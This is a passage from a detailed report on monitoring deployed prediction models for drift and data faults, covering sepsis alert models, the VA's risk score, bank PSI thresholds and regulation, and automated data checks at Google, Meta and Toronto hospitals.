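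| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

Epic's own range for this version was 0.83 to 0.86, so its benchmark was about right this time. On the same patients, the first version scored between 0.65 and 0.84, lower than the new version at every site. Even so, a hospital can't safely use a threshold chosen elsewhere. Michigan has to set its threshold at 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so with Emory's threshold of 37 it would have caught well under 60%.

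The last row of the table comes from a gap in the records. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, because those scores are too variable. The test therefore excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. Counting them as missed lowers the sensitivity at Michigan from 60% to 42%. No model could have warned of these cases more than an hour ahead, but the patients still had sepsis, and the number excluded depends on how fast the laboratory works.

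The new algorithm and the new definition may have contributed more to the improvement than local tuning did. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version without tuning at three Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston and found an AUROC of 0.86. The comparison with the other four systems is rough because the hospitals differ.

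Tuttle and colleagues also show that the AUROC depends heavily on the unit of measurement. They got 0.86 by counting each hospitalization once, using the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. When they instead tested every hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the average AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Many hospitals silence alerts for some hours after one appears. When the researchers simulated this with an eight-hour pause, the AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because an early false alert can suppress a later true one.

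Other evaluations of single predictions gave higher figures, such as 0.84 at Mass General Brigham, so 0.62 isn't typical. The averaging may explain part of the difference, since comparing patients only with others at the same hour of their stay removes some pairs that are easy to rank. A nurse who gets an alert is responding to a single prediction, so the figure for whole hospitalizations is a poor guide to how often she will find sepsis.

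In August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organizations still had the first. Outside results can come close to a vendor's figure for one model and fall well below it for another. Patel and colleagues pooled the outside evaluations of several Epic models. The deterioration index averaged 0.79, compared with 0.80 in Epic's documents, while the end-of-life index averaged 0.76, compared with 0.89.

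### A jump in alerts at 24 hospitals

Even a good local benchmark can go out of date within weeks. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from the first version of Epic's sepsis model around the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. They aligned the hospitals by the week of their first COVID-19 case and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

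| Week, counted from the first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| First case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Hospitals were cancelling planned operations, so the patients who remained were sicker on average. That explains part of the rise in the last column. Even if none of the roughly 3,500 patients no longer on the wards would have had an alert, the original 953 alerts would have come from 6,634 patients, a share of 14%. The share actually reached 21%, and the total number of alerts rose by 43%, which cancellations can't explain. Patients with COVID-19 must have produced many of the new alerts.

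Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so it is unclear from these counts whether the model had become worse. Some of the alerts may have been right, because COVID-19 can cause organ failure. They were still a problem for the staff, whose procedures mostly assumed bacterial infections. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, when nurses complained there were too many.

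In the eight weeks before the first case, the share had stayed at 9% or 10%. A threshold of 12% would have caused no false alarms in that time. For the 24 hospitals combined, it would have triggered a review in the second week after the first case. Hospitals can count alerts on the day they occur, long before anyone can confirm who had sepsis.

### A score that held steady for three years

The US Veterans Health Administration runs a risk score on a far larger scale, and for several years it barely changed. The Care Assessment Needs (CAN) score estimates how likely a veteran is to die or go into hospital within 90 days, and ranks more than five million people in primary care from 0 to 99. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) followed the version the agency trained on its 2016 records and deployed in January 2019.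 They recalculated the scores for each December from 2016 to 2020 and checked the outcomes the following March.

Staff treat veterans who score 90 or more, about a tenth of the total, as high-risk. The first two columns of figures below follow from the counts Kolla and colleagues report for this group.

| Scores from December | Precision | Sensitivity | All veterans who died or went into hospital |
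|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 18.3% | 48% | 3.8% |
| 2017 | 18.7% | 48% | 3.9% |
| 2018 | 18.4% | 47% | 3.9% |
| 2019 | 15.7% | 50% | 3.1% |
| 2020 | 14.3% | 48% | 3.0% |

Kolla and colleagues found no significant change in any of their six measures for the scores from 2016 to 2018, with outcomes up to March 2019. The inputs hardly changed either. A model's performance therefore doesn't have to decline as it ages. It probably helped that the agency had trained the score on the same population it was scoring, and that nothing like Boston's change of codes occurred. Kolla and colleagues warn that health systems with other record software or faster-changing care may see more drift.

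After that, precision fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. Kolla and colleagues estimate that the change in the false positive rate added 18,288 false positives, on top of more than 450,000. Accuracy was 89.9% at both the start and the end, so anyone monitoring only accuracy would have missed the drop in precision.

Almost all of the fall in precision came from the outcome becoming rarer. When a score always flags the top tenth, its precision is

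precision = sensitivity × (share of all veterans with the outcome) / (share flagged)

With a sensitivity of 48%, precision is about 18% when the outcome rate is 3.8% and about 14% when it is 3.0%. The score still ranked veterans about as well as before, which fits the study's stable AUROC. The drop in precision was real, and staff who contacted 100 flagged veterans now reached about 14 who would die or be hospitalized, instead of 18. The predicted probabilities had also become less accurate for the veterans at highest risk. But retraining could have done little to raise precision while fewer veterans were being hospitalized.

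Kolla and colleagues link the drift mainly to the pandemic, which changed how veterans used health care. Nineteen inputs shifted, including office visits, telehealth and laboratory values, while diagnoses and prescriptions changed little. However, precision fell most between the December 2018 and December 2019 scores. The 90 days after the December 2019 scores ended in March 2020, mostly before the pandemic disrupted US hospitals. Something else, perhaps a change in care or in how hospitals recorded it, may have contributed.

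The drift also distorted the share of high-risk veterans who had a palliative care visit, which the agency uses to judge its own care. This share stayed between 2.6% and 2.9% from 2018 to 2020, but the group it covered changed. Among the high-risk veterans who had such a visit, the share who neither died nor went into hospital within the 90 days rose from 61% to 69%.

Kolla and colleagues propose regular audits that a risk score would have to pass to stay in use, similar to the monitoring of drugs after approval. An audit would check performance, calibration, and changes in patients and working practices, and regulators could set limits on acceptable drift. Hospitals would alert users when a change was likely to affect care, and train staff not to rely too heavily on a score. Small, frequent shifts would call for recalibration, which adjusts the predicted probabilities, and large, lasting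 ones for retraining. Recalibration usually leaves the order of patients unchanged, so it wouldn't alter who is in the top tenth of a ranking like the CAN score. Unless an audit reports the outcome rate next to the precision, a change in how common the outcome is may be mistaken for a change in the model's performance.

### Taking a baseline on live records

To audit a risk score, a hospital needs a baseline from its own patients, because the same sepsis model needed a threshold of 14 at one site and 37 at another. The baseline also has to be recent, because a test on records from before a software change uses data the model no longer receives.

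Mass General Brigham took such a baseline before deciding whether to use the second version of Epic's model. Its staff matched the model's inputs to their own record codes and trained it on about 250,000 local encounters from early 2023. From March to August 2024, the model scored every adult patient every 15 minutes from live records, and the software stored the scores without showing them to clinicians. Dutta and colleagues found no drift from week to week. An alert threshold of 9 would have caught 82% of Sepsis-3 cases with a precision of 11%, and flagged 21% of all encounters. With these results, the hospitals could judge the burden on their staff before anyone received an alert.

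Live scores use only the data available at the time, whereas a finished chart also contains entries that staff made later. Hiding the scores from clinicians keeps alerts from affecting the outcome labels. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if clinicians order cultures and give antibiotics. If an alert prompts them to do both, it can help make the patient count as a sepsis case, and the model will look more accurate than it is. Wong, Currey and colleagues ran their test after the alerts had gone live and mention this risk, although the rate of sepsis at their sites had not noticeably changed.

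Along with the baseline, the hospital should write down how it defined sepsis, which patients it counted, the cut-off time for the scores, and whether it counted hospitalizations or single predictions. Otherwise a later result could differ from the baseline by 0.1 or more even with the same model and patients. When the record system changes, the hospital can run the model silently on the new system and measure a new baseline before turning the alerts back on.

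This will be slow at small hospitals. One with 10,000 adult encounters a year and sepsis in 3% of them sees about 25 cases a month. Chance alone would typically move a monthly sensitivity of 60% by about 10 percentage points, so the hospital would need several months of confirmed cases to recognise a real fall of that size.

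## Bank credit models: how numerical thresholds are set and what rules require

A bank may wait more than a year to find out whether a borrower will repay, while a hospital usually knows within days or weeks whether a patient developed sepsis. Banks therefore look for changes in the applications. Their usual tool is the population stability index (PSI), which compares the mix of applicants today with the mix when the bank built its model. The customary alarm levels, 0.10 and 0.25, are rules of thumb from a 1994 textbook, and the PSI can stay below both even when the data has a serious fault.

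### Why banks watch the applications

A credit scorecard gives each applicant points for facts such as income and past missed payments, then converts the total into a probability of default. Fair4All Finance's *RM09 Model Monitoring Policy* (2024), a guide for smaller British lenders such as credit unions, puts the usual wait for loan outcomes at 12 to 18 months. Suppose a database migration damages the income field in January 2026. A lender that waits for 12-month outcomes can't measure the effect on January's loans until January 2027, after it has spent another year making loans based on the damaged data.

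To shorten the wait for default data, Fair4All Finance suggests counting borrowers who miss two payments within six months as a stand-in for those who default within twelve, but this still leaves six months without information.

A bank sees repayments only from the people it lends to. If it refuses an applicant because a scorecard treats an unknown income as 0, the bank will never learn whether that person would have repaid. The default rate among accepted borrowers could therefore look healthy while the bank turned away good customers. But the acceptance rate would fall at once, and Fair4All Finance includes it among the figures to chart each month.

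### How the PSI works

To calculate the PSI, an analyst sorts the records into categories, such as income bands or ranges of the credit score, and compares each category's share with its share in the baseline data:

PSI = Σ (current share − baseline share) × ln(current share / baseline share)

The sum runs over all the categories, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose 5% of applications had no income figure when the bank built its model, and 20% have none now.

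| | Baseline | Now | Difference | ln of the ratio | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income missing | 5% | 20% | +0.15 | +1.386 | 0.208 |
| Income given | 95% | 80% | −0.15 | −0.172 | 0.026 |
| PSI | | | | | 0.234 |

A category that shrinks has a negative difference and a negative logarithm, so their product is positive and the terms can't cancel. If no share has changed, the PSI is 0.

By custom, a PSI below 0.10 needs no action, one between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for a closer look, and one above 0.25 calls for action on the model. A fourfold rise in missing incomes therefore doesn't reach the higher level. The missing share would have to climb to almost 14% before anyone took a closer look, and to nearly 21% before anyone had to act. In the earlier loan example, where zeros rose from 1% to 6% of the records and caused 400 extra errors, the PSI is only 0.09. (Some software draws the upper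 line lower. Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)* calls 0.2 a severe difference, which would include the rise in missing incomes.)

A code that did not exist in the baseline causes a different problem. Its baseline share is 0, so the formula divides by zero and the PSI becomes infinite. Analysts often avoid this by replacing the 0 with a tiny number, but the PSI then depends on the number they choose. If a new code covers 3% of records, a replacement of 0.01% gives a PSI of 0.17 and a replacement of 0.0001% gives 0.31. The same migration would therefore prompt a closer look at one bank and action at another. A list of unfamiliar codes would be more useful here than the PSI.

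The PSI also can't distinguish a change in the customers from a change in how the bank measures them. In *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023), du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues describe a scorecard that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of high risk. A new lender checks everybody's credit record for a marketing campaign, which adds one enquiry to each record, so many people look riskier although their finances haven't changed.

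### Where 0.10 and 0.25 come from

*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the index and both cut-offs to E. M. Lewis's textbook *Introduction to Credit Scoring* (1994). Lewis presented the cut-offs in an example, without deriving them from the number of records or the harm a shift would do. Yurdakul criticises the industry in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (2018) for using the cut-offs without knowing how often they raise an alarm by chance or miss a real change.

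The rate of chance alarms follows from the formula. When a category's current share p is close to its baseline share q, its term in the PSI is roughly (p − q)²/q. Suppose the population hasn't changed, and the analyst compares n new records with m baseline records. Chance then gives (p − q)² an average of about q(1 − q)(1/n + 1/m). Dividing by q and adding up the B categories gives

average PSI with no change ≈ (B − 1)(1/n + 1/m)

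With 10 categories, 100 new records and a baseline of 10,000, the average is 9 × 0.0101, or about 0.09. A credit union with 100 applications a month would exceed the 0.10 threshold in more than a third of months even if its applicants never changed. It could avoid most of these false alarms by combining three months of applications and using five score bands, which would lower the average to about 0.014.

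Yurdakul's alternative, which he developed further with Joshua Naranjo, is to set the alarm level according to the number of records and categories. Dividing the PSI by (1/n + 1/m) gives a figure that approximately follows a chi-square distribution, the standard distribution for sums of squared chance deviations. An analyst can look up the level that chance would exceed in only 5% of checks. For 10 categories and a baseline of 10,000, the levels are as follows:

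| New records | Average PSI by chance | Level that chance exceeds in 5% of checks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.091 | 0.171 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.019 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

The fixed cut-offs therefore trigger too easily for a credit union and, by this standard, extremely slowly for a large bank. In *On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards*, du Pisanie and Visagie (2020) simulated a million samples from an unchanged population at each of four sizes, from 1,000 to 1,000,000 records. The PSI did not reach 0.10 in any of them.

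Potgieter and colleagues compared the two approaches on anonymised portfolios from a large South African financial company. In each portfolio, the baseline had equal numbers of borrowers in every risk grade. Green means no action is needed, amber means a closer look is needed, and red means action is needed. The last column shows the result of their own method.

| Borrowers | Grades | PSI | Fixed cut-offs | Yurdakul and Naranjo | Potgieter and colleagues |
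|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 0.310 | Red | Green | Amber |
| 500 | 10 | 0.131 | Amber | Red | Red |
| 2,000 | 10 | 0.025 | Green | Red | Red |

The green result for the smallest portfolio depends on assuming that the baseline was also a sample of only 50 borrowers. The other two rows are more informative. Among the 2,000 borrowers, the grades each held between 8% and 13% of the total instead of 10%. Chance would rarely produce that, but this doesn't settle whether the bank should worry about it.

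### The case for simple fixed rules

When a bank has many records, statistical alarm levels flag changes too small to act on, because almost any real change is larger than chance would explain. In another simulation by du Pisanie and Visagie, with 100,000 customers, one grade's share fell from 10% to 9.5% and its neighbour's rose to 10.5%. The statistical test raised an alarm more than 99.9% of the time, though few lenders would rebuild a scorecard over such a small change. With 10,000 records in both samples, the test would raise an alarm if the share of missing incomes rose from 5% to about 5.6%.

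*Probability of Default* (Folpmers, 2021) recommends the PSI for practical reasons: it fits in a small table, is well known in the industry, and is favoured, though not typically required, by regulators such as the European Central Bank. Its fixed scale also lets a bank compare one month with the next. In a large portfolio, the number of records barely affects the PSI, so it reflects the size of a change, which is what a manager usually wants to know.

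The size of a change is still a poor guide to the harm it does. In Folpmers's worked example, the share of loans in the five riskiest of ten grades rises from 15.6% to 21.0%, yet the PSI is only 0.04, well within the green range. The index gives no extra weight to risky grades and would be the same if the loans had moved the other way. It also depends on how the analyst draws the bands. If ten bands that should hold 10% each alternate between 5% and 15%, the PSI is 0.275, but merging neighbouring pairs into five bands reduces it to 0.

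A better rule would trigger an alarm only when a change is both larger than chance would explain and large enough to matter. Du Pisanie and Visagie propose one in which the bank decides how far any category's share may move relative to its baseline, say by 20%, and adds a margin for chance. With ten grades, six of which qualify for loans, the alarm level is 43% for 1,000 records but only 22% for 100,000. If the share of missing incomes rose from 5% to 20%, that would be a 300% change, so this rule would easily catch it. However, rare categories trigger the alarm too readily, since a rise from 0.1% to 0.13% is already a 30% change.

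Potgieter and colleagues' method also allows a tolerance, but the setting they recommend shrinks as the portfolio grows. In the portfolio of 50 borrowers, the amber zone begins at a shift equivalent to about 2 borrowers per grade out of an expected 10. In a portfolio with 10,000 borrowers and 20 grades, it begins at about 15 out of 500, or 3%. A large bank that wanted to ignore small shifts would have to choose a wider tolerance itself.

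None of these rules measures the harm to the model's predictions. Minitab advises users to adjust their thresholds according to how well they match the model's performance, and a bank can do this with old loans whose outcomes it knows. It could blank out incomes in 10%, 15% and 20% of those records, much as Budach and colleagues damaged their tables, and measure how much the predictions worsen each time. If the predictions become unacceptably poor at 10%, the alarm for missing incomes should be set below 10%, whatever the PSI is.

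### A green, amber and red scheme

Banks usually combine the PSI with two measures that require outcome data. The Gini coefficient measures how well a score ranks borrowers. It equals twice the AUROC minus 1, so a random score has a Gini of 0% and a perfect one has 100%. Fair4All Finance gives a relative fall of 10% from the benchmark as a possible warning level. For a benchmark Gini of 60%, that level is 54%, which corresponds to a fall in AUROC from 0.80 to 0.77.

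The other measure compares the predicted default rate with the actual one. Fair4All Finance offers two kinds of limit for it. One is a fixed band 10% above and below the prediction, and the other is a range that the actual rate would fall outside by chance only 10% of the time. The choice matters a lot for a small lender. With 1,000 loans a month and a predicted default rate of 5%, the fixed band runs from 4.5% to 5.5%, and the actual rate would fall outside it by chance in more than four months out of ten. The statistical range runs from about 3.9% to 6.1%.

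A lender could arrange these limits as follows:

| Status | Trigger | Recipient | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | PSI below 0.10; Gini and default rate within their limits | The team that runs the model, in a monthly report | Keep using the model |
| Amber | PSI between 0.10 and 0.25, or a single breach of another limit | The model's owner and the data team | Find the inputs that moved and check again soon |
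| Red | PSI above 0.25, or breaches in several consecutive months | The committee responsible for models or risk | Review the model and its data feed, then decide on an action |

Waiting for a second breach before going to red prevents many false alarms. If chance causes a breach in one month out of ten, and the months are independent, both months in a given pair will breach by chance about 1% of the time. But the lender makes another month of loans while it waits. For a sudden jump in a single input, Fair4All Finance recommends investigating immediately, because the cause may be a data fault. Committees often meet only once a quarter, so the data team needs the authority to start investigating without them.

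Lenders should track each input as well as the final score. Two inputs can shift in opposite directions and leave the average score unchanged, as du Pisanie and colleagues point out. The more inputs a lender tests, though, the more false alarms it gets by chance.

A red PSI may be harmless. Fair4All Finance gives the example of a scorecard whose PSI stays above 0.25 for months while its Gini holds steady, which suggests that the model works well on the new mix of customers. However, the latest Gini measures scores from a year earlier, so it can't show whether a shift that began three months ago is harmless.

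The scheme can also miss faults in the records it excludes. Fair4All Finance lists accounts with missing or default (fallback) scores among those a lender may reasonably exclude from monitoring. If a migration stops the system from scoring some applications and the lender excludes them, monitoring won't show the failure. A lender can prevent this by reporting the number of exclusions each month and setting a threshold for it.

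Developers in other fields have borrowed the 0.25 cut-off. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI* (Nemteanu, Mancebo and colleagues, 2026) recommends it as an automatic alarm for small companies that build medical AI. The framework has not yet been tried in practice, and the paper illustrates it with an invented monthly log. In the log, a model's accuracy falls from 86% to 68% while the PSI rises from 0.07 to only 0.19, so the 0.25 alarm would not have gone off. The log's warnings depend on falling accuracy and fairness, which a lender couldn't have measured in time.

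### From an alarm to a repair

After an alarm, reviewers usually start with the input that shifted most. A gradual change suggests new kinds of customer, while a sudden step suggests a change in lending policy or a data fault. Splitting the records by source can often show the cause. Suppose 2,000 of the bank's 10,000 applications in the PSI example came through branches that had just moved to a new system. In those branches, 1,600 applications have no income recorded, compared with 400 of the other 8,000. The PSI is 3.2 for the migrated branches and 0 for the rest, whereas the combined figure of 0.23 was only amber.

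Here the bank should repair the feed. It can recover the incomes from the old system, rescore the affected applications and write to people it wrongly refused. If the old system also lacks an applicant's income, a clerk can ask the applicant. This record-level review covers the 1,600 records that the model-level review identified.

Recalibration is suitable when the model still ranks borrowers correctly but its estimate of overall risk is wrong, as when interest rates rise and 5% of borrowers default instead of the predicted 4%. It wouldn't help with the missing incomes, because those errors are concentrated in one group and adjusting everyone's predictions would make them less accurate for other borrowers.

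Retraining makes sense when the inputs predict default differently from before, or when the bank has better data to add. It is slow because the outcomes of the new training loans must be known. The bank in the example could not train a model on 12-month outcomes from the migrated records until a year after the migration. If it retrained then without repairing the feed, the model would learn to treat a missing income as a sign that an application came from those branches. Repairing the feed later would create a new mismatch.

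If the fault is serious and the repair will take weeks, the bank can suspend the model for the affected applications and have staff decide them. A milder option is an overlay, a manual correction to the model's output, such as sending every application with no income recorded to an underwriter regardless of its score. The bank has to decide in advance who may switch the model off, because a committee that meets quarterly can't respond the same day.

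### What the US guidance covers

American regulators leave all of these thresholds to the banks. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued joint guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaces SR 11-7, the main US guidance on model risk since 2011, and SR 21-8, a 2021 statement on banks' anti-money-laundering models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdraws a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models.

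Under SR 26-2, monitoring means evaluating whether a model performs as expected when products, clients, market conditions or the relevance of its data change. A good monitoring plan may include procedures for responding to problems. If a model's results persistently fall outside the bank's "established performance thresholds", the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or redevelop it. Each bank sets these thresholds itself. The guidance contains no PSI cut-off, minimum Gini or fixed reporting schedule.

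The agencies' guidance is not binding, and they write that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act against a bank that breaks the law, or whose poor control of its models amounts to an unsafe or unsound practice. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other AI models remain within the guidance. A single loan decision could therefore involve both covered and excluded models. If a language model misreads a digit on a scanned payslip and a conventional scorecard uses the resulting income figure, SR 26-2 applies to the scorecard but not to the language model that made the error. The agencies still expect a bank's general risk management to cover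 the excluded tools, and the quality of a scorecard's inputs is part of the risk that banks should assess under SR 26-2. The agencies also announced plans to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

### The EU's monitoring duty and its dates

The European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, and a bank that builds such a system for its own use is its provider. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as it is in use, following a written plan, but prescribes no metric or threshold.

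Most of the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved them to 2 December 2027 for the group that includes credit scoring (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026) and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by EU safety law (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

The start date for Article 72 is less clear. The postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 72 is in a later chapter. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the monitoring duty for AI in regulated products. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so the duty probably won't affect credit models in practice before December 2027.

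*EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a template, by 2 September 2027. That is three months before the credit-scoring duties begin, so banks will have little time to use the guidance. The template could set out which figures a plan should contain, but banks would not have to use it.

### Gaps in the methods

Regulators would have trouble choosing numerical thresholds even if they wanted to. NIST AI 800-4, the report on monitoring by Rao and colleagues, draws on 87 papers and the three workshops, and it lists a lack of trusted standards for monitoring methods as a gap across the field. One participant said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Others complained that every use has its own metrics, which makes common tools hard to build, and that people ignore the uncertainty in monitoring results.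 The PSI cut-offs have had the same fault since 1994 because they don't account for the number of records.

NIST AI 800-4 also contains no thresholds, because it documents problems and does not set requirements. It mainly covers generative AI, which SR 26-2 excludes. A bank can start with the customary cut-offs for a scorecard and test them on old loans, but for a language model that reads payslips it has to choose both the measure and the limit. It could begin by having a clerk check the model's income figures against the scans and measuring the share that are wrong.

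## Watching inputs when outcomes come late: Google's data checks and seven Toronto hospitals

A credit scorecard may have a few dozen inputs, so one analyst can chart the PSI of each, but models at large internet companies have tens of thousands. Google and Meta therefore use software that checks each new batch of data automatically. Researchers in Toronto instead tried a single test on the predictions of a hospital model. These checks find changes in the data long before outcome labels arrive. It is harder to tell whether a change has made the model less accurate, and the methods for doing so rest on assumptions that corrupted records often break.

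### Checking each batch against a schema

*Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Breck et al., 2019) describes the system Google built to detect anomalies in the data its models learn from and use. Hundreds of Google's product teams use the system, which checks several petabytes (millions of gigabytes) of data a day.

The system compares data with a schema, a list of what each column should contain. For a bank's loan applications, it would work like this:

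1. The software summarises past data. For each column it records the type of value, the share of records that have one, and the values that occur.
2. It drafts a schema from this summary. The draft might say that income is a number, that at least 95% of records have one, and that employment is "employed", "self-employed" or "retired". An engineer corrects the draft, perhaps adding that income can't be negative.
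3. The software checks every new batch against the schema. If a branch on a new system sends the code "SE", the software reports an unfamiliar value and proposes adding it to the list.
4. The engineer decides whether the data or the schema is wrong. Adding "SE" to the schema stops the alert, but the model still hasn't learned what the code means.

A check like this would have caught the Boston hospital's change of record system on the first day, because familiar codes vanished and new ones appeared. It would miss an unknown income recorded as 0, because 0 is a valid number. To catch such faults, the software also compares how common each value is in two batches. One of its measures is the largest change in any single value's share. If missing incomes recorded as 0 rise from 5% to 20% of applications, this measure is 15 percentage points, which is easier to interpret than the PSI of 0.23 for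 the same change.

The system makes the same comparison between training data and live data, which often come from different programs. It can also match individual records that appear in both and compare them value by value. Using these checks, the Google Play team found that a few inputs to its app recommendation model were always present in the training data but always missing from the live logs. When the team removed the mismatch, installations from the store's main page rose by 2% in a live experiment.

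### Fewer alarms from 20,000 columns

Many corrupted batches pass a schema check. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta tried to catch them. Meta retrains its models every few hours or days on the latest data, so a short-lived fault can affect the next version of a model. For example, if the sound fails in a new release of the Facebook app, the model learns from records with wrong audio columns, and its predictions suffer again once engineers fix the sound. Testing the retrained model on held-out records may not reveal this, because those records probably have the same fault.

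Meta first encouraged its engineers to set an alert for any column whose completeness dropped by more than 30%. The alerts produced so many false alarms that the engineers silenced them. Some spent months adjusting the threshold by hand, but the best value differed greatly between datasets, and they eventually gave up on the method.

Much of the trouble comes from the number of columns. If an unchanged column has a 5% chance of failing its daily test, 20,000 columns produce about 1,000 false alerts a day. A stricter limit of three standard deviations from the recent average would still produce about 54, assuming daily variation follows a normal curve. Some real faults are also harmless because they affect columns the model hardly uses.

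Shankar and colleagues' method, GATE, first groups columns that usually move together, such as those recording whether someone watched a video for one, two or five seconds. For every column, it calculates six daily statistics, including completeness, the mean and the number of distinct values, and measures how many standard deviations each is from its recent average. It then averages these distances within each group. If one of 20 audio columns is 4 standard deviations from its recent average and the rest vary normally, the group's average distance is about 1, close to its usual 0.8, but if all 20 are that far off, it is 4. GATE then compares the day with the most similar earlier days that had no failure, so an ordinary Saturday doesn't raise an alarm just because it differs from Friday.

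Shankar and colleagues tested GATE on two Instagram datasets, each covering about a month and more than 20,000 columns. With the alarm set to catch 90% of failures, GATE's precision was on average 2.1 times that of an earlier method. The best method's precision was 2.9 times the earlier method's in the dataset with fewer failures and 1.3 times in the other. These figures are rough because the first dataset had only about 5 to 10 days with failures, depending on the definition. A large drop in users' clicks also counted as a failure, even if the model had predicted it, so some alarms counted as correct may have been raised when the model's predictions were still accurate.

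Grouping columns also helped engineers find causes. One model had performed badly for several days, and most of its more than 10,000 columns had at least one unusual statistic. Many of the columns in the group that GATE ranked as most abnormal concerned audio, which pointed the engineers to a fault in the sound.

### One test on a hospital model's predictions

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of many columns by testing a model's outputs instead of its inputs. Their model estimates every 24 hours whether a patient on a general medical ward will die in hospital within two weeks. It uses 91 inputs, including laboratory results, blood transfusions and imaging reports. The records cover 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and August 2020.

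They used a two-sample test, which asks whether two sets of records could plausibly have come from the same source:

1. The model predicts a risk of death for a group of earlier patients and a group of recent ones.
2. The software gives every pair of patients a similarity score, which is high when their predicted risks are close. It averages the scores within each group and between the groups.
3. It adds the two within-group averages and subtracts twice the between-group average. The result, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is near 0 if the groups have the same mix of risks.
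4. It shuffles all the patients into two random groups many times and repeats the calculation. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a result as large as the real one, it raises an alarm.

For example, if similarity averages 0.80 within each group and 0.79 between them, the discrepancy is 0.02. If only 10 of 1,000 shuffles produce a discrepancy that large, chance is an unlikely explanation.

A test on outputs is largely insensitive to changes in columns that barely affect the predictions, and it replaces 91 tests with one. But like any two-sample test, it detects a difference without measuring harm. Subasri and colleagues measured harm separately, using the patients' actual outcomes. The table gives their main results.

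| Change | Did the test raise an alarm? | Effect on AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| From one sex to the other | No | Similar for men and women |
| From community to academic hospitals | Yes | Down 0.05 for patients aged 65 or over; up 0.07 for younger ones |
| From academic to community hospitals | No | The model transferred well |
| More sensitive troponin test at two hospitals | No | No separate figure |
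| Different number of BNP tests at one hospital | Yes | Down 0.26 for nervous-system diseases and 0.23 for mental and neurodevelopmental disorders |
| Different number of D-dimer tests at the same hospital | Yes | Down 0.16 for digestive diseases, 0.11 for tumours and 0.09 for circulatory diseases |

Troponin is a sign of heart damage, BNP of heart failure, and D-dimer of blood clots. A better troponin test caused no alarm, but changes in how many BNP and D-dimer tests one hospital ran caused alarms and large losses. A model can learn from which patients doctors choose to test, as in the earlier example of the hospital complication, and that clue means something different when testing habits change.

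The size of the losses is less certain than the printed margins suggest. Subasri and colleagues calculated those margins by training the model five times from different random starting points, so the margins don't account for chance differences in which patients were in a small diagnosis group. With so many groups, a few are likely to show a large fall by chance.

The choice of time window also mattered, because a long window can dilute a change that lasts a few weeks. Comparing the whole pandemic period with earlier years produced no alarm, but a rolling 14-day window detected a shift in April 2020, during the first wave and lockdown.

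### Retraining after an alarm

Subasri and colleagues then used the alarm to decide when to retrain the model. They simulated daily monitoring from March 2019 to August 2020. The best settings tested 1,000 hospital stays at a time, raised an alarm only when chance would produce so large a difference in the inputs less than 1% of the time, and retrained on the previous 60 days of records. Longer training erased what the model had learned earlier and fit it too closely to recent patients.

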